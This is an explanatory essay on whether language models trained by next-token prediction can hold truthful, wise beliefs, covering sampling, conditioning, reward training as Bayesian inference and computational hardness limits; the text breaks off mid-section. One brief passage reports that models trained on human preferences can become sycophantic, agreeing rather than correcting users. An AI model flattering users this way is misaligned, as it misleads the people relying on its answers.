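# Can next-token prediction produce truthful and wise beliefs?

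## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network, a kind of mathematical function, until it predicts a vast collection of human writing well. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all began as models of this kind. Human writing contains a lot of knowledge, but also error, fiction, flattery and guesswork. Can a system that learns by predicting this writing come to hold true beliefs and give good advice, or can it only reproduce what people tend to write?

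In 2023, two commenters stated the opposing answers to this question unusually plainly under a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the risks of AI. The post, *Memetic Judo #3*, argued against dismissing language models as "stochastic parrots", machines that string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Its argument was that the brain is a physical system, mathematics can approximate any physical system, and a large enough neural network can approximate any function, so a language model could in principle be as intelligent as a person.

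One commenter went further, arguing that the class of next-token predictors includes one that answers a request for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with a correct proof. The other commenter, a sceptic, replied that this would be mostly luck, since a stochastic model is "only incidentally a truth generator". The first held that some possible language model always gives "the wisest, most truthful response", and that it, like every other language model, does this by predicting the next token. The sceptic replied that this is different from predicting a token from the statistical regularities of the training data, and that a model that does the latter is rather poor at reliably producing truth. The first suggested that the difference might disappear with infinite, truthful training data, and added that people also form their beliefs from "training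 data" and can tell a science textbook from a fantasy novel. The sceptic saw no evidence that people do so by token prediction alone.

Neither gave way. Their main claims are nevertheless compatible, though it takes some detail about how these systems work to see why.

### How a next-token predictor works

A language model reads the prompt "Can lightning strike the same place twice? Answer:" as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, it might give 0.60 to "No", 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "It", as in "It can, and often does". (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.) A separate routine then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer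 text, and this repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

During training, the model doesn't need to draw a token, because the text already contains the next one. At each position the model incurs a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the web page continues with "No", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it continues with "Yes", the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The penalty is zero when the model was certain of the right token, and very large when it gave that token a probability close to zero. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty depends on what the page's author wrote, so it reflects the facts about lightning only to the extent that the author described them accurately.

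Temperature is a setting on the sampling routine, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the LessWrong exchange, the defender of next-token prediction pointed to temperature zero as an answer to the charge that language models are random. Temperature zero does remove the randomness, but it does nothing to make answers true. Here it makes matters worse, because the routine picks the false "No" every time, compared with six times in ten at temperature 1.

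The prompt affects truthfulness more than the temperature does. If a page from a meteorology textbook comes before the same question, the probability of "Yes" should rise, because text that follows such a page is usually correct about lightning. This is called conditioning, which means restricting a distribution to the cases that fit some given information. The defender was referring to conditioning when saying that much of the trouble is convincing the model, through the prompt, that one wants truth and not fiction.

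A base model is trained only on prediction. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses chosen examples of good replies and training by reward. In reward training, people or automatic checks score whole replies, and the procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a framework for governing what AI systems optimise, argues that a model trained for likelihood alone can become a "popularity parrot", which repeats common associations because they are common, while a model trained on people's preferences can become sycophantic, because agreement often scores higher than correction.

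Today's assistants are therefore not pure predictors of text. Arguments about the training objective apply fully only to base models, while arguments about the format, in which a system produces text one token at a time from a table of probabilities, apply to assistants as well. Neither kind of argument establishes how a model works internally. *Against LLM Reductionism* points out that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes a model's output, but that we can't infer from this training how the model functions.

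### Two distributions and three questions

The corpus distribution, P, gives the probability of each text occurring in the source of the training data, which consists of the web, digitised books, computer code and whatever else the developers collect. The truthful-agent distribution, Q, gives the probability that a wise and truthful agent would produce each text in reply to each prompt. For the question about lightning, P and Q might look like this, again with invented numbers.

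| Next token | P (what the source contains) | Q (what the truthful agent would write) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On text from the source, a predictor that uses the probabilities in the P column has an average log loss of about 0.90, and one that uses the Q column has an average log loss of about 3.03. Training on this prompt would therefore push a truthful model away from the truth. This result depends on the assumption that most authors repeat the proverb. Where most authors know the answer and have no reason to write anything else, as with the capital of France, the two columns are nearly the same and the conflict goes away.

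The LessWrong dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a next-token predictor that matches Q exists. The second is whether a network of realistic size can compute that predictor's probabilities, token by token. The third is whether training on text would produce such a network.

The claim about the wisest, most truthful model is hard to fault as an answer to the question of existence, because the chain rule of probability breaks any distribution over whole texts, including Q, into next-token probabilities. But the same reasoning shows that a next-token predictor exists for any other behavior, such as always giving the most foolish response. The fact that a next-token predictor can be wise is therefore no reason to expect that a particular one will be.

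On computation, the defenders in the same thread relied on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that large enough neural networks can approximate any suitably well-behaved function. Another commenter objected by analogy that a restricted programming language cannot express some computations even when the hardware could perform them. The objection has some force, because the theorem concerns networks of unlimited size and does not show that a network of a particular design, with a fixed number of steps per token, can do the work. It also provides no method for finding the right numbers to put in the network.

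The sceptic's claim was about learning. A predictor that matches Q can exist, and a large network might be able to compute it, even if training on P produces a very different predictor. So the two main claims are compatible. The appeal to infinite truthful training data partly concedes the sceptic's point, since it replaces P with a source much closer to Q. A bolder reply would keep P and argue that a good enough predictor of ordinary text could work out what someone wiser than the people who wrote it would write, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed.

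### Truthful, calibrated, coherent

Q needs clear definitions of "truthful" and "wise". Here, an agent is truthful if what it asserts is true and it admits when it doesn't know something. It doesn't have to volunteer everything it knows. Truth means agreement with how things are, so a person who sincerely repeats the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice is honest but not truthful. No agent has all the facts, so Q has to be relative to some body of evidence. For example, a truthful agent asked who will win an election next year gives odds and reasons.

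Those odds are calibrated if they match how often the claims prove true. For example, about 70 percent of the claims the agent rates 70 percent likely should prove true. Beliefs are coherent if they follow logic and the rules of probability. To be coherent, someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70 percent likely must think a dry day is 30 percent likely, and cannot think rain with thunder is more likely than rain.

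Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other, and neither amounts to knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. A conspiracy theorist may hold a coherent set of beliefs that is entirely false.

With language models, it is also easy to confuse probabilities about text with probabilities about the world. The 0.60 for "No" is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what comes next on a page from the source, but badly wrong as the probability that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Much of the disagreement over whether these systems have beliefs is about whether, and when, good probabilities about the world can be obtained from probabilities about text.

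### What "wise" can mean

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) drew on a few decades of empirical psychology research on wisdom to ask what a wise AI would be. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning problems that analysis and optimisation cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves conflicting values that share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation is far outside anyone's experience, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about how things might unfold. The rules conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"), so a wise person also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking.

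Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. She notices what she does not know, looks for another view, considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits the value of that view, and defers to it. Knowing more facts about cardiology would not have replaced these steps.

In the version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, Johnson and colleagues add a distinction between two kinds of metacognition that bears directly on Q. One kind, such as checking one's memory or a calculation, improves performance on tasks with a clear standard of accuracy. The other, which they call perspectival metacognition, deals with several standpoints that may be impossible to reconcile, and it aims more for clarity about the situation than for a single correct answer. They also note that most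 psychological models make concern for others and for the common good central to wisdom.

For the purposes of Q, a wise agent knows the limits of its knowledge, weighs the perspectives that bear on a matter, and judges well what matters in it. Some of these abilities are easier to check than others. Knowledge of one's limits is the easiest, because one can compare stated confidence with results. Johnson and colleagues observe that existing tests of metacognition focus on calibration for this reason, using methods that work even on animals, but that these tests miss most of what people use wise judgment for in ordinary life. One can partly check deference by counting how often the junior colleague was right over many cases. One can also check whether a reply reports each party's view accurately and whether it leaves out anyone the decision affects. It is harder to check how much weight each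 party should get, or what to care about when a family's peace conflicts with a fair division of its money. Thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about that last question even when they know all the facts.

Q is therefore not a single distribution. A true reply to a factual question can be phrased in many ways, but the facts rule out most candidates. A contested question has one Q for each defensible view of what matters. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, builds this into a proposed test of whether an AI system's advice stays sound as circumstances change. A panel of specialists, ethical or institutional reviewers and representatives of the people affected decides in advance which responses are acceptable and which changes should matter. For example, the advice should change when an audit uncovers a new risk, but not when a user merely insists. Where reasonable assumptions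 lead to different verdicts, the scenario has several reference answers and the system is scored separately against each. A system gets no credit for stability if it consistently repeats a mistake, and calibrated uncertainty alone does not count as good judgment. Piran has so far tried out the statistics in simulations and applied an earlier scoring scheme to 71 records, but the test has not yet been validated. Using several reference answers still seems right, because calling a predictor "the wisest" means little without saying whose reference it is judged against.

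Another objection to defining wisdom by output is that a system could emulate a wise person's decisions without being wise itself. Johnson and colleagues argue that training would tend to yield such a system, because it normally scores what a model produces and not how the model arrived at it. How much this matters depends on which of the three questions one is asking. It is a weak objection to the existence of a wise predictor, because a predictor that matched Q on every possible prompt would also give the wise reply to every follow-up, demand for reasons and strange new case. Whatever it still lacked would make no difference to anyone who took its advice. The objection is serious, however, as a worry about what training finds, because real training tests a model on a limited sample. Two networks can agree on the whole sample, one because it weighs the considerations and the other because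 it has picked up the tone of people who do, and then give different answers on the first case outside the sample.

### What the parrot argument claims

The phrase "stochastic parrot", which started the LessWrong quarrel, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper concerns practical harm: training text over-represents the views of privileged people, and developers gather more of it than they can document. The phrase itself is part of an argument about meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only forms. On their account, the model stitches forms together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning themselves because they cannot help looking for a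 mind behind words. When they call such text only "seemingly coherent", they mean that it appears to hang together, which is different from coherence among beliefs.

*Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a blog post, traces the premise to earlier work by Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate about things outside language. The post objects that the argument no longer describes the systems under discussion, because every major model since GPT-4 has trained on images or other material besides text. Their data are therefore not all form, but that doesn't settle whether what they say is true, since a system may connect the word "lightning" with pictures of lightning and still repeat the proverb.

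People have since used the label for many purposes. Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, distinguishes seven claims associated with it and judges each one.

| Claim | What it asserts | Verdict of Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics of which token follows which | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar material | Ill or dead |
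| Unreasoning | The internal process is of the wrong kind to be reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | The model cannot genuinely update its beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social normative | The model cannot answer for what it says | Valid on its own premises, beyond refutation |
| Spiritual | Some non-computational ingredient is missing | Beyond refutation |

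Four of these bear on belief. The Markovian claim would rule belief out, because a table of which words follow which cannot contain a view about lightning. Manheim rejects the claim because modern models learn rich internal representations that carry over to new material. He is right about the substance, but the name "Markovian" can be confusing. A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed limit on how much text it can read is a Markov chain if all of that text counts as the state. This is true whether the model looks up its probabilities in a table of counts or derives them from an elaborate internal picture of the world.

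According to the frozen claim, a model whose numbers no longer change after training can only complete patterns and never revises a belief. Manheim replies that models have long been able to learn from material in the prompt, and that newer systems can also use external storage and tools. Putting the textbook page before the lightning question is a small example of learning from the prompt. Such evidence shows that a model's answers respond to new information, but researchers can measure separately whether the answers change by the amount the rules of probability require.

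The claim that models are unreasoning includes a denial that they revise beliefs in response to reasons. Manheim thinks whether the claim is true depends on what counts as reasoning. If reasoning means giving suitable responses to suitable inputs, current models increasingly qualify. If it requires a particular inner mechanism, critics have to name the mechanism before anyone can look for it.

The social normative claim concerns what it takes to assert something. A person who asserts that a bridge is safe can be held responsible if it isn't. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one way to distinguish communicative intent from steering a model's output is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of that output. This test is separate from accuracy, since a predictor could match Q exactly without anyone being accountable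 for what it produces, and a company could take responsibility for every sentence from a predictor that makes many errors.

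## What the next-token format can express

A system that writes one token at a time can give its answers the same probabilities as one that composes a whole answer before giving it. The chain rule converts any distribution over finite texts into next-token probabilities without changing the probability of any text.

### From whole answers to next tokens

According to the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

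P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the last token, yₙ, is the marker that ends the text. The rule is an identity, so it holds however the text was produced, even if its author spent a year planning it.

Suppose a truthful agent, asked whether lightning can strike the same place twice, gives one of four answers, again with invented probabilities.

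| Whole answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes, often | 0.39 |
| It can | 0.10 |
| No rule prevents it | 0.01 |

The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that begin with it. "Yes" has probability 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, "It" has 0.10 and "No" has 0.01, which are the figures for Q in the earlier table. After "Yes", the end marker has probability 0.50/0.89 ≈ 0.56 and "often" has 0.39/0.89 ≈ 0.44 (ignoring the comma). Sampling from these probabilities produces "Yes, often" with probability 0.89 × 0.44 ≈ 0.39, which matches the table.

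*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, proves that this procedure works for every distribution over finite texts. The total for an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with it. The probability of a next token is the total for the opening with that token added, divided by the total for the opening without it. When these fractions are multiplied along a text, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the probability of the whole text.

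The procedure fails only for openings that the agent would never write, because it would have to divide by zero. The next-token probabilities after such an opening can take any values without affecting the proof. This gap can matter in practice, because someone who types the beginning of the reply as well as the prompt can include a falsehood that no truthful agent would have written. Unless the definition of Q also covers that case, a predictor can match Q everywhere else and still continue such an opening in any way.

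A set of next-token probabilities doesn't always define a distribution over finite texts, because some of the probability may go to text that never ends. In a two-symbol example from the course notes, the model repeats the first symbol with probability 0.7, moves to the second with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. Once it reaches the second symbol, it never stops. If the text starts with the first symbol, it has only a one-third chance of ending. A length limit fixes this by giving the end marker probability 1 at the last position.

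*Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out that writing from left to right is only one way to apply the chain rule. A system could produce the last token first and work backwards. It would use different probabilities at each step but still give each text the same probability as a left-to-right system would.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) observe in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the argument covers any imaginable distribution, so it doesn't depend on what the texts are about. If Q exists, every defensible version of it can be written in next-token form, and so can the answers of a consistent liar.

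### Is one token at a time short-sighted?

The order in which a next-token predictor outputs tokens doesn't determine what information goes into each probability. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that these predictors are merely impressive improvisers. On this view, people who write or solve problems imagine a plan, try it in their heads and go back when it fails, while a predictor commits to each token as it goes. This is a reasonable worry about how particular systems work, but it isn't a sound objection to the format.

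Suppose that, after some prompt, P gives the first token *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* a probability of 0.4. Perhaps *a* begins a bold, specific claim and *b* a careful one. The finished answer is true 20 percent of the time after *a* and 90 percent of the time after *b*. What should the first-token probabilities be if the system must give only true answers, in the same proportions as P does?

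Out of 100 answers drawn from P, 60 begin with *a*, and 12 of those are true. The other 40 begin with *b*, and 36 of those are true. Conditioning on truth keeps only the 48 true answers, so the first token is *a* with probability 12/48 = 0.25 and *b* with probability 36/48 = 0.75. Neither token is true or false by itself, but these probabilities depend on how often the full answers that begin with each token are true.

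A short-sighted system would instead choose the first token by P and take truth into account only when finishing the answer. It would still begin with *a* six times in ten, and would then have to use one of the few true endings that remained.

A next-token predictor reproduces a distribution only when the sampling routine draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature zero, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls the greedy setting, the first token from P would always be *a*. Even if the system drew the rest of the answer normally, the share of true answers would fall from 48 percent to 20 percent.

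Another objection is that small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if a predictor has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 percent. The calculation assumes that only one response is right and that a wrong token can't be corrected. Those assumptions fit long multiplication better than advice, which can take many acceptable forms and can correct itself partway through. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a predictor with accurate probabilities might still get the right result if a procedure checked for errors and backtracked. A predictor that matches Q exactly makes no such errors, so the objection applies to approximations of Q rather than to the next-token format. Bachmann and Nagarajan think training is the deeper problem, because it may fail to produce an accurate predictor.

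### Tilting a distribution toward truth

Conditioning on truth is all or nothing: it keeps an answer or discards it. A more flexible method gives every text x a score r(x) for truthfulness and reweights P accordingly:

Q(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that controls how much the score changes P. A large β leaves P almost unchanged, while a small β lets differences in score change it a lot.

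To get the next-token form, let s be an opening, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all the ways in which P would complete it. Adding up the formula for Q over every text that begins with s gives P(s) × W(s)/Z. The same sum for the opening with one more token y gives P(sy) × W(sy)/Z. Dividing the total for the longer opening by the total for the shorter one removes Z:

Q(y | s) = P(y | s) × W(sy) / W(s)

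So the system multiplies each token's ordinary probability by how promising its continuations are relative to the average over all tokens. In the example, conditioning on truth means giving true answers a weight of 1 and false ones a weight of 0, so W is 0.2 after *a*, 0.9 after *b* and 0.48 at the start. The probability of *a* is then 0.6 × 0.2/0.48 = 0.25, as before.

If a true answer scores 1 and a false one scores 0, β determines how far the distribution moves.

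| β | First token *a* | First token *b* | Finished answer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Tilting P by a score for truth alone doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally true answers. If most of the true answers in P are trivial, most of the answers after tilting will be trivial too, so a wise Q needs a score that rewards more than truth. Finding someone who could supply that score is a separate problem.

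If P gives every text some positive probability, tilting can also produce any distribution Q by setting r(x) to β ln(Q(x)/P(x)). For example, reversing the sign of the truth score produces the liar. With β close to 0, the liar begins with *a* about 92 percent of the time, because 48 of the 52 false answers begin with *a*.

### Models that score whole texts

The letter W hides a good deal of foresight, and it connects next-token prediction to a family of models that seem to work quite differently. An energy-based model gives a single score to each complete text. The probability of the text is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of such exponentials over all texts. Because the score applies to the finished text, a model of this kind can judge an opening by where it leads. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*,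 proved that the two families correspond one to one. ("Autoregressive" describes models that feed their own earlier tokens back in as input.)

Their construction splits the score of a text into a reward r(s, y) for each token y added to an opening s. If only the finished text has a score, the last token carries all of it. A next-token model instead has a score q(s, y) for each possible next token, which it turns into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. For the end marker, q equals r. For every other token,

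q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(sy)

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q(s, y)) over all possible next tokens. One starts at the ends of the texts and works backwards, so that each V sums up everything that could follow. To go the other way, one subtracts V. Each table of token rewards gives exactly one table of next-token scores and the reverse, and both tables assign the same probability to every text. The proof assumes a maximum length, and it treats the scores as entries in an enormous table with a place for every possible opening.

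The equation for q is a version of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best course of action afterwards. The soft equation replaces the value of the best course with the logarithm of a sum over all possible continuations, in which better ones count for more. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used this equation to describe agents that look ahead, and Blondel and colleagues derived it from the chain rule alone.

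The tilted distribution fits this scheme if the reward includes the logarithm of P as well as the truth score. In the example with β = 1, V adds ln 1.34 to ln P(*a*) and ln 2.55 to ln P(*b*). The totals are about −0.22 for *a* and 0.02 for *b*, so *b* becomes more likely than *a* even though *a* is more likely under P. Exponentiating and normalizing the totals gives the probabilities in the table, 0.44 and 0.56.

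In the plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (ICML 2026), Blondel and colleagues conclude that a system that has learned to predict the next token perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. This conclusion depends on the prediction being perfect. They acknowledge that the next-token score, q, must account for both the immediate reward and the value of every possible future, using only the text so far. Computing q explicitly from whole-text scores takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

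In tests on synthetic models small enough that the probabilities of all possible texts could be added up, a network that scored whole texts reached the same minimum loss as one that predicted next tokens. This agrees with the algebra, but it doesn't show how close a large model would come to the minimum.

### Reward training as Bayesian inference

The tilted distribution is the target of a common form of reward training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the base model's. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

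Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed what this training would produce if it fully succeeded. Write π₀ for the base model, π for the new one and Q for π₀ tilted by the score. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, rearranges the quantity that training tries to maximise:

average score − β × KL(π, π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, Q)

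The term β ln Z does not depend on π, so the new model does best when its divergence from Q is zero, which means it equals Q.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing some evidence. Multiplying each probability by how well the evidence fits that possibility, then rescaling, gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. In the running example, the odds of a true answer start at 0.48 to 0.52. At β = 1, the score multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, which raises the probability of a true answer to 0.72.

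Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. An assistant that repeats one excellent sentence about lightning may do little harm, but the collapse also destroys the spread of probabilities that could show the model's uncertainty. With the penalty, answers with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

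On the Bayesian reading, training can fail either because the score defines the wrong target or because training misses the target the score defines. Calling the score "evidence" doesn't guarantee that it favors truth. The formula works for any score, so if raters reward agreement, the posterior moves toward agreement. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of using predictive models, adds that in practice explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

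### What universal approximation adds

So far Q has been a table with a row for every possible opening. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the ten-token openings alone would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. A language model therefore has to replace the table with a network, and the universal approximation theorems concern how closely a network can approximate it.

A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough, according to classical theorems reviewed in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025). Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a similar result for the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019). A transformer passes information between tokens through attention layers.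 Even with very narrow layers, it can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, provided it has enough layers and receives the position of each token.

Their transformers could use tokens on both sides of a position, but a next-token predictor can use only the text so far, so Blondel and colleagues rely on a later theorem about transformers with that restriction. They show that if every next-token score is within ε of its correct value, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution over texts and the intended distribution Q is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. If the maximum length is ten times as large, the scores must be ten times as accurate to keep the same bound.

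The networks in these theorems can be enormous. Yun and colleagues divide the input space into a grid, and one step of their construction needs δ⁻ᵈ + 1 attention layers, where δ is the grid spacing and d is how many numbers encode each token. With a spacing of one tenth and ten numbers per token, that is about ten billion layers. Large models use thousands of numbers per token. A function with a convenient structure may need far fewer layers, but the general theorem does not establish whether Q has such a structure.

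The theorems give no method for finding the network's numbers, and they also leave out data. They assume someone has already specified the function, but nobody has a list of what a wise agent would say to every prompt.

The existence claim refutes the argument that a model cannot be truthful because it only predicts the next token, since a predictor that matches Q also only predicts the next token. But a very weak claim is enough to refute that argument, as the LessWrong example of the Riemann hypothesis shows. If a proof exists, some distribution gives it probability 1 in reply to a request for one, and the next-token form of that distribution gives probability 1 to each token of the proof in turn. Writing down those probabilities would require already having the proof. If no proof exists, no predictor of any design can supply one. The claim that some next-token predictor would answer with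 a correct proof therefore amounts to the claim that a correct proof exists.

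## What can be computed and learned one token at a time

By the chain rule, every distribution over finite texts can be expressed as next-token probabilities, but those probabilities may take too long to compute. For some distributions, a short program can write a complete text in a fraction of a second, but no known efficient program can correctly continue such a text from its first half.

### A product and its factors

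Suppose the prompt is "Choose two random prime numbers of the same length and write their product, followed by the two primes." With two-digit primes, a possible reply is "8633, 89, 97". An ordinary program can choose the primes, multiply them in memory and print the product first. This is easy even when the primes have hundreds of digits.

A next-token predictor has no memory of this kind. It must write the product first, and then predict the first prime from only the text so far. After "8633," the correct probabilities for the next digit are 0.5 for "8" and 0.5 for "9", because 89 and 97 are the only primes whose product is 8633 and either could come first. To work this out, the predictor has to factor 8633, which is easy. Nobody knows how to factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a realistic time on an ordinary computer, and widely used encryption depends on this.

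Wu (2023) turned the example into a proof in *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*. If a predictor matches the intended distribution, anyone can factor such a product by entering it as the start of the reply, because the next two numbers the predictor outputs will be the factors. An efficient predictor for this task would therefore be an efficient method of factoring, which cryptographers assume does not exist.

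An efficient predictor can't even come close. It could try to write only products that it happens to know how to factor, but if factoring is hard for almost all products, there are too few of these to help. As the primes get longer, Wu showed, the total variation distance between the predictor's distribution and the intended one approaches 1. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts, so 1 is the maximum.)

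The difficulty disappears if the prompt asks for the primes before their product. The predictor chooses the primes digit by digit, reads them back and multiplies them. Wu compares the hard order, with the product first, to a detective story, in which the author chooses the culprit before planting the clues but the reader sees the clues first. A system that writes the clues before choosing a culprit must then find one who fits them.

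### Hard probabilities

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this problem affects a broad class of distributions. They considered models that compute each next-token probability in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. For some distributions, a program can efficiently score any complete text, but computing the next-token probabilities, even approximately, is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. The proof links each formula to a particular next-token probability, so a predictor that got all of these probabilities right could be used to determine which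 formulas have a solution.

Some sets of valid texts are easy to check, but any such model must give zero probability to some valid text or positive probability to some invalid one. A system may therefore be able to recognise a correct finished answer but not to write answers from left to right without error.

More training would not remove this limit. Lin and colleagues allowed the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, to be set using any amount of data and computation, or even by an all-knowing adviser. They still found that the number of parameters must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof relies on the standard assumption that no efficient program can solve NP-hard problems, even with extra information of polynomial size for each input length. Because the result concerns growth, it doesn't establish how large a model must be for texts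 of a particular length, and a large enough table could store any set of answers.

Lin and colleagues compared four kinds of model by what each one gives up.

| Kind of model | Parameters stay compact | Scoring a given text is efficient | Sampling a text is efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard next-token model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next-token model with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes |
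| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

The standard model has all three conveniences, but it can represent fewer distributions. This is consistent with the one-to-one correspondence that Blondel and colleagues found between energy-based and next-token models. The correspondence guarantees that a matching table of next-token scores exists, but the difficulty is in computing its entries.

### The price of conditioning on truth

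Conditioning P on truth, as in the earlier example with tokens *a* and *b*, requires knowing what share of the possible endings are true after each opening. Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing such shares exactly can be intractable even when every ordinary next-token probability is easy to compute. Even the simpler condition that the text end at a fixed length makes the problem #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

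The proof uses logical formulas, but factoring shows the same effect. Suppose a model writes two random two-digit numbers, then adds "match" if their product is 8633 and "no match" otherwise. Its next-token probabilities are easy to compute, since each digit has probability 0.1 and the verdict takes one multiplication. But if we condition on the verdict being "match", the first digit must be 8 or 9, and finding this out requires factoring 8633.

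By contrast, conditioning on an opening is easy, because the system starts from that opening and continues. Including the textbook page before the question about lightning therefore takes almost no extra computation. But requiring the finished answer to be true sets a condition on text that the system hasn't written yet.

We can meet such a condition exactly by drawing complete answers from P until one passes a check. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the probability that an answer passes. In the earlier example, 48 percent of answers were true, so it would take about two attempts. The factoring model matches 8633 only twice in 10,000 attempts, and with 300-digit numbers the chance is about 2 in 10⁶⁰⁰. The hardness proof concerns the worst case, so it is less worrying for everyday questions that a model often gets right, provided someone can check the answers.

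Pachet and Roy also showed that finding the single most likely complete text is NP-hard. Generating at temperature zero doesn't find it, because that method picks one token at a time and never compares whole texts. They note that language models asked for a line with an exact number of syllables often miss by one, a familiar symptom of approximate methods.

### What any efficient left-to-right writer can do

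The limits that Lin and colleagues found apply to models that compute probabilities. A system may be able to sample from a distribution without computing its probabilities. For example, to choose a random prime one digit at a time, it can try random endings for the digits written so far until one makes a prime, then write only the next digit of that prime. This gives each digit the right probability, although the system never counts the primes that begin with each sequence of digits.

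Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, therefore allowed any efficient procedure for choosing the next token. At each step, the procedure could use randomness and reread all the text so far. They did not restrict the network's design or training, and the procedure could even be built with full knowledge of the target distribution.

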